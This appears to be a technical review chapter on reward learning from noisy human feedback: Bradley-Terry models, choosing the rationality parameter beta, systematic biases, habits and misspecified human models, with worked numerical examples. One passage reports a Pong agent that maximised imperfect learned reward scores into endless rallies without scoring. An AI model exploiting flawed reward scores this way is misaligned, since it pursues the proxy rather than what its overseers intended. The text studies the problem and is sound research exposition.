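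With β = 1, a person picks the better option with probability 0.731 and the worse one with probability 0.269. Each answer for option 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.731/0.269, which is *e*, or about 2.72. The one answer for option 2 divides them by the same number. After ten answers the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{option 1 better} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{option 1 worse} \mid \text{answers})} = e^{9} \times e^{-1} = e^{8} \approx 2{,}981$$

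or about 3,000 to 1. The odd answer has cost the system a factor of about 2.7 compared with leaving it out, and nothing more.

That confidence depends on the ten answers being independent and on one of the two hypotheses being true. If the person misread option 2 at the start and then repeated themselves from memory, the nine answers provide little more evidence than one. The odds depend only on the difference between the counts, so 508 answers against 500 would also give 3,000 to 1. But if either hypothesis were true, about 737 of those 1,008 answers should have gone to the better option. Although the odds between the two hypotheses don't show it, a split so close to even suggests that the real gap is far smaller than one unit or that the person is answering nearly at random.

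A system that estimates the gap instead of choosing between two values would settle on the gap that predicts nine answers in ten for option 1, which is log 9, or about 2.2. If all ten answers had favoured option 1, there would be no best estimate, because a bigger gap always makes that result more probable. Milli and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a robot that has received a single order. So a noisy-rational model that keeps only the most probable reward function moves towards extreme confidence whenever the feedback is consistent, unless a prior or some other constraint limits the size of its estimates. Christiano and colleagues added a penalty on large network weights, and adjusted it so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

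### What mistakes reveal

Under the noisy-rational model, mistakes also carry information. If people pick the detour over the short path 73 per cent of the time, the detour's reward is one unit higher (with β = 1), and if they pick it 99.3 per cent of the time, it is five units higher. A person who never erred would pick the detour every time in both cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward more narrowly than error-free ones, which reveal only the order of the options.

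When its actions carry risk, a robot needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose a shortcut saves the robot one unit of time but has a one-in-ten chance of staining the rug. The shortcut is worth taking only if a stain is less than ten times as bad as a one-unit delay. Error-free comparisons reveal only that a stain is worse than a delay, which isn't enough to decide whether to take the shortcut.

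Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing each pair often enough to know the frequencies. If people instead erred one time in ten regardless of the gap, they would pick the detour 90 per cent of the time whether the rug mattered a little or enormously, and the frequencies would again show only the order of preference.

### A flat chance of a random answer

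Real raters probably do both. They hesitate over close calls, and now and then they press the wrong key on an easy one. The standard formula has no room for the second kind of error, because it makes mistakes vanishingly rare once the gap is large, which is why Christiano and colleagues added their 10 per cent chance of a random answer. Half of the random answers land on each option, so if $\sigma(g)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap $g$, the probability of picking the better option becomes

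$$P = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(g)$$

which never rises above 95 per cent.

Treating feedback as evidence changes how a reward model learns from a surprising label. Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's answer. The slope of that loss measures how strongly one label pulls on the estimated gap between two options' scores. The table gives this pull for a label that contradicts the current estimate, with β = 1.

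| Estimated gap that the label contradicts | Pull in the standard model | Pull with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In the standard model, more surprising labels have more influence on the learned reward. If the model allows for random answers, a label's influence grows with mild surprise and then fades, because a careless click becomes the likelier explanation. The standard model can sustain a reward gap of five only if fewer than about one label in 150 contradicts it, while the version with random answers can sustain that gap with about one in 18. If raters get one easy question in 20 wrong, the standard model can't learn a gap larger than about 2.9, however obvious the right answer is.

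Treating feedback as evidence also weakens justified objections, because they look the same as mistakes. If the reward model wrongly favours one clip by five units, each rater who correctly disagrees has about a ninth of the influence they would have if feedback were treated as truth. Enough of these raters can still reverse the estimate, but it takes longer.

It is unknown how much the adjustment helped. Christiano and colleagues report that their modifications as a group improved results in early experiments, but when they later tested the system with parts removed one at a time, they did not try removing this one. Their results do give some idea of how much human error hurts performance with the adjustment in place. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated labels to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did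 about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this shortfall could be due to labelling mistakes, inconsistency between raters and an uneven pace of work.

### Ordinary reward models already allow for noise

The standard way of training reward models already treats feedback as evidence. Its loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, usually with β fixed at one. When raters contradict each other, the estimated gap in reward between the two options shrinks, and no single label can rule out a reward function.

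Even if feedback is treated as evidence when the reward is fitted, reinforcement learning then treats the fitted scores as the true reward and maximizes them. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. The labels in that test were simulated and free of errors, but they didn't cover the situations the policy later reached. The scores for those situations were guesses, and the policy was trained to maximize them as though they were correct.

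A standard reward model also assumes that people's errors aren't biased in one direction. In its formula, only a difference in reward can make one option more popular than another. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters pick the longer one 60 per cent of the time. The model can fit this only by giving the longer answer a higher reward, by about 0.4 units. Changing β changes the size of this error but not its direction. Adding a fixed chance that raters choose at random doesn't help either, since random choices favour neither answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for this reason that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fall short of their own aims. In some of the environments that *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) examines, where people err systematically, the noisy-rational model predicts their behaviour no better than random guessing.

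## How much weight should one answer get?

In the noisy-rational model, the rationality level β sets how far a single answer moves the system's beliefs, and a poor choice of β can reverse what the system learns. Ghosal and colleagues note that researchers usually leave β at 1 or pick one value for every kind of feedback.

Suppose the owner of the dish-carrying robot compares the detour with the short path ten times and picks the detour nine times. The system considers two reward functions, which start out equally likely. Under one, the rug matters and the detour is better by three units. Under the other, the rug doesn't matter and the two trips are equally good, so each answer is a coin flip whatever β is. With σ as the Bradley-Terry probability, the odds that the rug matters are

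$$\frac{\sigma(3\beta)^{9}\,\sigma(-3\beta)}{0.5^{10}}$$

| Assumed β | Odds after ten answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 to 1 that the rug matters |
| 0.3 | 14 to 1 that it matters |
| 1 | 31 to 1 that it matters |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 that it matters |
| 3 | 8 to 1 that it doesn't |
| 5 | 3,200 to 1 that it doesn't |

The odds peak at about 40 to 1 when β is 0.73, which means a person facing a gap of three units errs one time in ten. With a lower β, the system reaches the same conclusion less confidently. With a β above about 2.3, it reaches the opposite conclusion, because someone that reliable would almost never pick the short path if the rug mattered. It is then more likely that all ten choices were coin flips.

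### Why overestimating β is worse

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions that help to explain this asymmetry. In one, they argue that if a person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β, so a cautious setting does no harm. This result is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the noisy-rational formula. Under the full formula, a candidate that exaggerates the gap between two trips fits an error-free answer better than the true reward function does. A weaker version holds for comparisons. At any β above zero, a correct answer has a probability of at least a half under the true reward function, and less than a half under any candidate that ranks the two trips the other way.

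Another proposition is that a higher β makes the posterior more confident. That confidence does damage when the person makes a mistake. If they choose an option $c$ that is worth $d$ less than the best one, the likelihood of the true reward function $r^*$ satisfies

$$P(c \mid r^*) \le \exp(-\beta d)$$

because the denominator of the formula includes the best option. For a choice that is two units worse, the limit is 14 per cent at β = 1 and about one in 22,000 at β = 5.

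Correct answers can't make up for this. In the rug example, each answer for the detour can at most double the odds that the rug matters, because a coin flip would already produce that answer half the time, while the one answer for the short path can lower the odds without limit.

### Experiments with a fitted β

Ghosal and colleagues compared a fitted β with a default of β = 1 on ten-by-ten grids with squares of four colours and a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each colour a value, and the robot kept a posterior over 1,000 candidate functions. In the fitted version, a simulated person first gave feedback five times under each of four known reward functions, and the robot picked the β that made this feedback most probable. The person then gave five pieces of feedback under an unknown reward function, and the robot followed the best policy for the average reward under its posterior.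 The default version skipped the first stage. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it would with the true reward function and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted version did much better than the default and about as well as a version given the true β. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals. When the default was too low, regret barely changed, although the estimated rewards were less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side.

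They also simulated people with systematic biases, whom no value of β describes correctly. Fitting β still lowered regret from demonstrations when the person was short-sighted or weighed only the most intense moments of a trip. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β didn't help when the person was too optimistic or pessimistic about where their moves would lead, because the best-fitting β differed between reward functions and a value fitted on known reward functions transferred poorly to others.

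Seven people, aged 21 to 58, then gave real feedback. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five reward functions, which the screen displayed as points per colour. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the participant pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

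Fitting β worked better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the system chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

A study this small can show that assuming β = 1 sometimes worsens results with real human errors as well as simulated ones, but not how much avoiding that assumption would help with other people or tasks. Each participant contributed five of the 35 trials, so the trials aren't independent, and p-values that treat them as independent overstate the evidence. The participants were also trying to earn points on a screen rather than pursuing their own wishes, and the researchers had designed the interface to cause mistakes.

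### Why comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations

A demonstration is a choice among all possible trips, so a skilful one rules out many reward functions. When Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people the same β for every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative kind at high β, but comparisons were more informative at low β.

They explain the reversal with a small artificial example. A few options reveal a lot about the reward, while many more bland ones reveal little. As β falls, a demonstrator chooses closer to random and will probably pick a bland option because there are more of them. A comparison removes the bland options. The robot can offer one trip straight across the rug and another well clear of it, so even an unreliable owner has to choose between two revealing answers.

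The robot has to guess which comparison to offer. If the owner might care about any one of ten things, a question about the rug has only a one-in-ten chance of addressing the right one, whereas a good demonstration would show which one matters. In the artificial example, comparisons and demonstrations were equally informative at a β of about 1.

A wrong β can make a system ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop signals and 10 for comparisons. A system that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons, and correcting β when choosing what to ask greatly improved the results. In another simulation, the system overestimated β for every kind of feedback, and correcting β mattered more when interpreting the answers than when choosing what to ask.

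People may also be reliable about one aspect of a task and careless about another. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps it away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to another person. The system detects this from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance to the other person, and asks the teacher to compare pairs of trips that differ in that distance. It also tells the teacher what to look at, and sets β to zero for every other feature when it interprets the answer. In simulation, discarding the unreliable inferences improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, discarding these inferences and telling teachers what to look at each helped, and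 doing both helped more.

### The price of caution

A low β protects against mistakes, but it also reduces what the system learns from each answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calculates the Fisher information in one comparison, which measures how much it reveals about the gap in reward when β is known:

$$I = \beta^2\,p(1-p) \le \frac{\beta^2}{4}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of picking the better option. After $n$ answers, the standard error of a good estimate of the gap is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. When the gap is small, $p$ is close to a half, and reducing the standard error to half a unit takes about 16 answers at β = 1, 64 at β = 0.5 and 1,600 at β = 0.1, since the number needed is proportional to 1/β².

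The square has two causes, which are easiest to see when the system only has to decide whether option 1 is one unit better or one unit worse than option 2. First, each answer multiplies or divides the odds by $e^{\beta}$, so a lower β means a smaller change. Second, a person with a low β gives almost as many wrong answers as right ones, so most of the changes cancel out. On average, the logarithm of the odds grows by about β²/2 per answer. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about ten answers at β = 1 and about 920 at β = 0.1.

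Trusting a reliable person too little does less harm than this, because only the first cause applies. If the person always answers correctly, a system that assumes β = 0.1 needs 47 answers to reach odds of 100 to 1, compared with five for a system that assumes β = 1.

A very high true β also has a drawback, because mistakes help to reveal the size of a gap. Answers are most informative when the person picks the better option about 92 per cent of the time. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) use this in a simulated system that consults professors to recommend research papers, where the right recommendation depends on how much more relevant one type of paper is than another. They point out that a noisy professor (β = 0.01) can sometimes be more informative than a nearly perfect one (β = 50). By Xing's formula, though, estimating a gap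 to within one unit would take about 40,000 answers from the noisy professor, so a moderately reliable professor would be far more useful than either.

### When a wrong β makes no difference

Milli and colleagues prove a result that seems to conflict with these experiments. A robot that acts on its maximum-likelihood estimate takes the same actions whether its β is right or wrong. The reason is that β and the reward enter the noisy-rational formula only as a product. If the owner picks the detour nine times in ten, the product of β and the gap is about 2.2. A robot that assumes β = 1 estimates a gap of 2.2, and one that assumes β = 10 estimates a gap of 0.22. Both take the detour. In general, with β defined so that higher means more reliable,

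$$\hat r_{\text{wrong }\beta} = \frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}}\;\hat r_{\text{right }\beta}$$

and multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which action is best.

The proof assumes that the estimated reward can grow or shrink. Ghosal and colleagues gave all 1,000 candidate reward functions the same overall size, so their system couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling. The system also acted on the average over its posterior. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that does this is not protected from a wrong β, because β determines how much evidence it takes to overcome the prior.

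Suppose a robot starts with odds of 20 to 1 that the short path is one unit better than the detour rather than one unit worse. The owner picks the detour once. If the robot assumes β = 1, the odds for the short path fall to about 7 to 1, and it still takes the short path. If it assumes β = 5, the odds become about 7 to 1 in favour of the detour.

Even with a maximum-likelihood estimate, the scale of the reward matters when the robot weighs it against something with a fixed value. If the designer has set the penalty for the detour's extra time at one unit, a robot that estimates the rug's value at 2.2 will go around it, and one that estimates it at 0.22 will drive across.

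Rescaling also can't correct for a β that varies between questions. Xing gives an example in which A is truly the best of three answers and C the worst. Raters prefer A to each of the others 60 per cent of the time, but they prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time because B's advantage over C is much easier to notice. Every majority is correct, yet a standard reward model ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing found inconsistencies that no single set of scores can reproduce and that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008). They were small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could also have caused them.

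An ordinary reward model is close to a maximum-likelihood estimate, so the overall value of β has little effect on how it ranks answers. Differences in reliability between raters, questions and kinds of feedback matter more.

### Why choices alone can't reveal β

β cannot be measured from choices alone, because choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap, the same product that protects a maximum-likelihood robot. If an owner picks the detour 73 per cent of the time, they may have a β of 1 and a gap of one unit, or a β of 0.1 and a gap of ten. Xing shows that collecting more answers makes the estimate of the product more precise but never separates β from the gap. A near-even split can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters rarely notice.

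A designer can settle the ambiguity by fixing the scale of the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits models to individual users, requires the reward weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so that only one β fits the data. This constraint is a convention and adds no information about the person.

When the scale of the reward does matter, an error in β causes a proportional error in the reward. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) derives a bound of this kind. If the estimate of β is 10 per cent too high, the estimated gaps will be about 9 per cent too small, on top of any other error.

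### Calibration with a known reward

Researchers can measure β by giving people a reward function and watching how well they follow it. If a participant knows that one path is worth two points more than another and picks the better path 88 per cent of the time, then β is log(0.88/0.12)/2, or about 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires such a calibration reward. Ghosal and colleagues recovered β with an average error of about 0.05 in simulation.

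Calibration assumes that people make mistakes as often when pursuing a reward function they were given as when expressing their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt a given reward function. The method would be especially hard to apply to chatbot answers, because nobody has a scoring rule for tact or clarity.

The way researchers present the known reward can also change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned a reward function and then compared short clips of behaviour. Some saw the total reward within each clip, and others saw how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Each group's preferences shifted towards the model of choice based on the information it saw. A β measured with this information on screen may not apply without it.

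### Comparing annotators with each other

Designers can learn who is more reliable without knowing the reward if several people answer the same questions and want the same things. Suppose one annotator picks the better of two answers 73 per cent of the time and another picks it 95 per cent of the time. Their log-odds are 1 and 2.9. Each figure is the annotator's β multiplied by the difference in reward between the two answers. That difference is the same for both annotators, so the second's β is 2.9 times the first's, however large the difference is.

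Freedman and colleagues tested this method on simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1. After they rescaled the estimates so that the larger equalled 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a nearly random teacher from a reliable one, but not to make much finer distinctions. Their system also chose which teacher to ask, and in simulation it earned more reward than a version that asked teachers at random.

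*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) estimates the rewards and the annotators' reliability together. Its method recovers the ratios between annotators' β values without calibration data if the annotators share the same preferences. In the paper's experiments, the method produced more useful rewards than treating all annotators as equally rational.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model data. Its method repeatedly estimates which answer is truly preferred and how reliable each annotator is, using each estimate to improve the other. If errors are independent, a vote from an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is truly preferred by 9. A vote from one who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies them by 1.5. One vote from a 90 per cent annotator therefore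 outweighs five from 60 per cent annotators, which together multiply the odds by only 7.6.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a simpler correction, scoring each annotator's consistency and multiplying their part of the training loss by that score. This has a different effect from lowering β. If an annotator picks one answer nine times in ten, a weight of one half makes those ten choices count as five, but they still imply a gap of 2.2. Halving β would double the implied gap to 4.4, because a less reliable annotator would need a larger difference to choose so consistently. Horter and colleagues use an AI judge to vary β between individual labels.

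Estimating reliability from agreement works badly when annotators want different things, because a person with unusual preferences will look careless. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may also vary with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system that prefers to ask "reliable" people could end up rarely asking some groups. They recommend checking the estimates for such patterns and limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions.

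## What if people's errors all point the same way?

Adjusting β helps when a person's mistakes go in both directions. It helps much less when someone makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose someone can walk two steps to a prize worth one unit, or ten steps to a prize worth three. On reflection they would prefer the bigger prize, but they are short-sighted and take the near one nine times in ten. A noisy-rational learner with β = 1 has to infer from these choices which prize is worth one unit and which is worth three. Its model assumes that people plan far enough ahead for the eight extra steps not to matter.

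Each trip to the near prize multiplies the odds that it is the bigger prize by e², or about 7.4, and each trip to the far prize divides them by the same number. After ten trips, nine of them to the near prize, the odds are e¹⁶, or about nine million to one, in favour of the wrong reward function. After twenty trips in the same proportion, they are about 79 trillion to one. Lowering β to 0.1 only slows this down. The odds are then about 5 to 1 after ten trips and about nine million to one after a hundred.

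A learner that estimates the gap between the prizes does no better. It concludes that the near prize is 2.2 units better than the other, when it is actually two units worse. The standard error shrinks from about 0.33 after 100 trips to 0.03 after 10,000, so more data makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. In general, such a learner converges on the candidate reward function that best predicts what the person does, which may not be the true one if the learner's model of the person is wrong.

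The same ten trips can also lead to the right answer. Suppose the learner correctly models this person as valuing a prize of size $R$ that is $t$ steps away at $\gamma^t R$, with γ = 0.8. The near prize is then worth 0.64 to them and the far one 0.32, and a β of 7 reproduces their choice of the near prize nine times in ten. If the near prize were the bigger one, this person would almost never walk to the other. Their one trip to the far prize is therefore strong evidence that the far prize is bigger, and after all ten trips the odds are roughly 13,000 to 1 in favour of the true reward function.

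### Biases as changes to planning

Many reinforcement learning programs plan with the Bellman equation, which values a state by looking one step ahead:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates biased people by changing one part of this equation at a time.

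| Part changed | Bias | How the simulated person plans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Random error | Picks better actions more often, as in the noisy-rational model |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power $n$ and rescales |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales |
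| Reward | Loss aversion | Gives losses a different weight from gains and compresses large amounts of either |
| Adding up reward over time | Attention to peaks | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Uses a lower γ, stops planning after $h$ steps, or discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

With $n = 2$, for example, an action that works 80 per cent of the time seems to work 94 per cent of the time. With $ω = 3.16$, a 50 per cent chance of winning one unit rather than nothing feels like a 96 per cent chance.

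### What a known bias reveals

Researchers can't assign biases to volunteers or look up anybody's true reward function, so Chan and colleagues simulated both. They built 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave a reward, each at one of four levels, which made 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a single bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner was given the bias and its exact strength, and calculated the full posterior. The researchers scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function. Lower is better, and an even guess among the 64 candidates scores 4.16.

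Given enough steps, the learner inferred the reward better from people with any of the biases except loss aversion, at some strength, than from a perfect planner. With 30 steps, the most informative people were optimists with ω = 3.16, followed by people with $n$ = 0.1, who treat the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then noisy-rational people with β = 10. These comparisons used each bias at its best strength. At many other strengths, a known bias made the reward harder to infer.

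A second simulation, on an icy five-by-five grid with two prizes and holes to avoid, shows why biased behaviour can be more informative than perfect planning. If the far prize is worth four, a perfect planner detours around a hole to reach it whether the near prize is worth zero or one. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the near prize if it is worth anything. An observer can therefore tell whether the near prize is worth zero or one only from the short-sighted planner's route, much as random mistakes reveal the size of a reward gap.

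Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who merges between two cars and places one of four possible weights on keeping up speed. Assigning equal probability to each weight gives a log loss of 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing from their driving. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They didn't test this with people, and the drivers who left the road are one reason for caution.

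### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

These gains disappear if the learner is wrong about the kind of bias. When it assumed noisy rationality with β = 10 for everyone, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This can happen when the learner is confidently wrong. If it gives the true reward function a one-in-a-thousand chance, its log loss is 6.9, compared with 4.16 for an even guess. In both the random worlds and the driving task, the wrong assumption harmed learning far more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another. A designer may therefore gain more from finding out how people err than from recruiting people who err less.

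The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact to help. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still beat one that assumed noisy rationality, as did a learner that mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting or vice versa. Chan and colleagues say that a learner does need a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. Fitting β, as Ghosal and colleagues did, takes less work but is a less complete remedy.

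Each of these simulated people had a single bias, defined by a formula the researchers wrote, whereas real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described.

### Habits

The noisy-rational model treats mistakes as independent, but people tend to repeat the same ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* gives the example of a commuter who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A noisy-rational model that already has the commuter's reward function still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it ignores the earlier choices.

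The alternative is to assume that people choose a whole policy, including its habits, and that better policies are more likely:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from following policy π. Seeing someone take route A on four mornings raises the probability of every policy that favours route A, so the model predicts route A on the fifth.

Habits also affect how much a learner should infer about the reward. If the commuter chose route A once and then stuck to it, the learner should count the four mornings as one answer.

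There are far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes the current state and a random vector, and each vector produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. The model then infers which policies fit a real person's actions so far.

The researchers tested the new model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game about cooking and delivering soup. In all three kitchens, it predicted a player's next action nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other people, while the noisy-rational model did no better than chance. It did this even though it had to adapt to each player within a game lasting less than three minutes. The researchers also trained AI partners with each model, and those trained with the new model played consistently better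 with a simulated human than those trained with the noisy-rational one. Giving the partners a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if adapting to habits is the main advantage.

The game's reward was known throughout, and the researchers left reward learning to future work. The model still assumes that better policies are more common. It can describe one commuter's odd habit, but if nearly every commuter wrongly prefers route A, a learner using the model will conclude that route A is better.

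### Options the person never had

People can also mislead a robot without choosing badly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packaging, and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

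The researchers simulated such misunderstandings on four grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of routes, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. Each row covers 24 pairs of sets, and a negative number means the misunderstanding helped.

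| What the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most misunderstandings did no harm. A few large losses, the worst of them 24.7, drove the average in the last row. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set, in which that route was the worst. The robot therefore concluded that they wanted long trips through lava, the opposite of the truth.

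The first two rows mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would pick the same route from either their own set or the robot's, and swapping the two sets gives an equally likely case, then every harmful misunderstanding is matched by an equally helpful one, so the expected loss is zero.

These sets were random, and real misunderstandings may be less balanced. In one more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, which forced them through lava. The robot wrongly assumed that they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava but stopped short of the goal, and it lost 0.666.

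Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming people have too many options, because this makes disastrous cases rarer. But the robot in the peanut example assumed too many options and still misjudged the shopper's preferences, so the advice reduces rare disasters at the risk of smaller and probably more frequent errors. If a person does something the robot's model ruled out, the robot at least has proof that its assumptions are wrong and can fall back on a safe policy.

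### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No model of people is perfect, so a designer needs to know whether an almost correct model leads to an almost correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Let $\pi^*$ be the person's true behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model of it. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the maximum-likelihood estimate under the assumed model. The researchers measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$, which averages, over the person's actions, the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its probability under the model. It is zero if the model is exactly right.

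The discouraging theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. However small ε is, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every state and under every reward function, whose most likely actions are exactly the ones demonstrated, and for whom

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta - \theta'\|^2$$

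The factor of a half is too large. If the parameter lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25. The proof supports a factor of about a quarter, so an arbitrarily small flaw in the model can still cause a very large error.

To prove the theorem, Hong and colleagues start with the demonstrations and invent a person to fit them. Suppose the actions are steering-wheel angles. This person strongly favours the demonstrated angles, but only when their true reward is far from the one the learner will infer. Each favoured range is so narrow that it barely affects the divergence and the person would hardly ever steer within it. The demonstrations would therefore be a very unlikely sample, and the researchers consider this situation unlikely in practice.

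The encouraging theorem assumes that the behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some constant $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*))\big]$$

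where the average on the right is over the states that the person visits. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the error in the human model. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore makes the largest possible distance between the inferred and true parameters ten times smaller.

With unlimited data, the reason is short. Let $K(\theta)$ be the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model with parameters θ. The maximum-likelihood learner picks the $\tilde\theta$ that minimises $K$. Log-concavity makes $K$ rise at least as fast as $c/2$ times the squared distance from that minimum, so

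$$\tfrac{c}{2}\,\|\theta^* - \tilde\theta\|^2 \;\le\; K(\theta^*) - K(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; K(\theta^*)$$

and $K(\theta^*)$ is the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity of both the person and the model. This argument needs it only of the model, which a designer can inspect.

### Does the assumption hold?

For a single comparison in the noisy-rational model with β = 1, the curve bends downwards by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the better option. If the designer knows the gap is at most two units, $c$ is about 0.105, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.44 units. If the gap could be as large as five units, the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.7 units.

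Tasks with several steps can break the assumption. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid where stepping up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Stepping up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who steps up therefore gives evidence for both low and high values of θ, so the curve has two peaks. A small error in the human model could then make the learner pick the wrong peak. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

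Even when the assumption holds, the bound may be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues also show that if the person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

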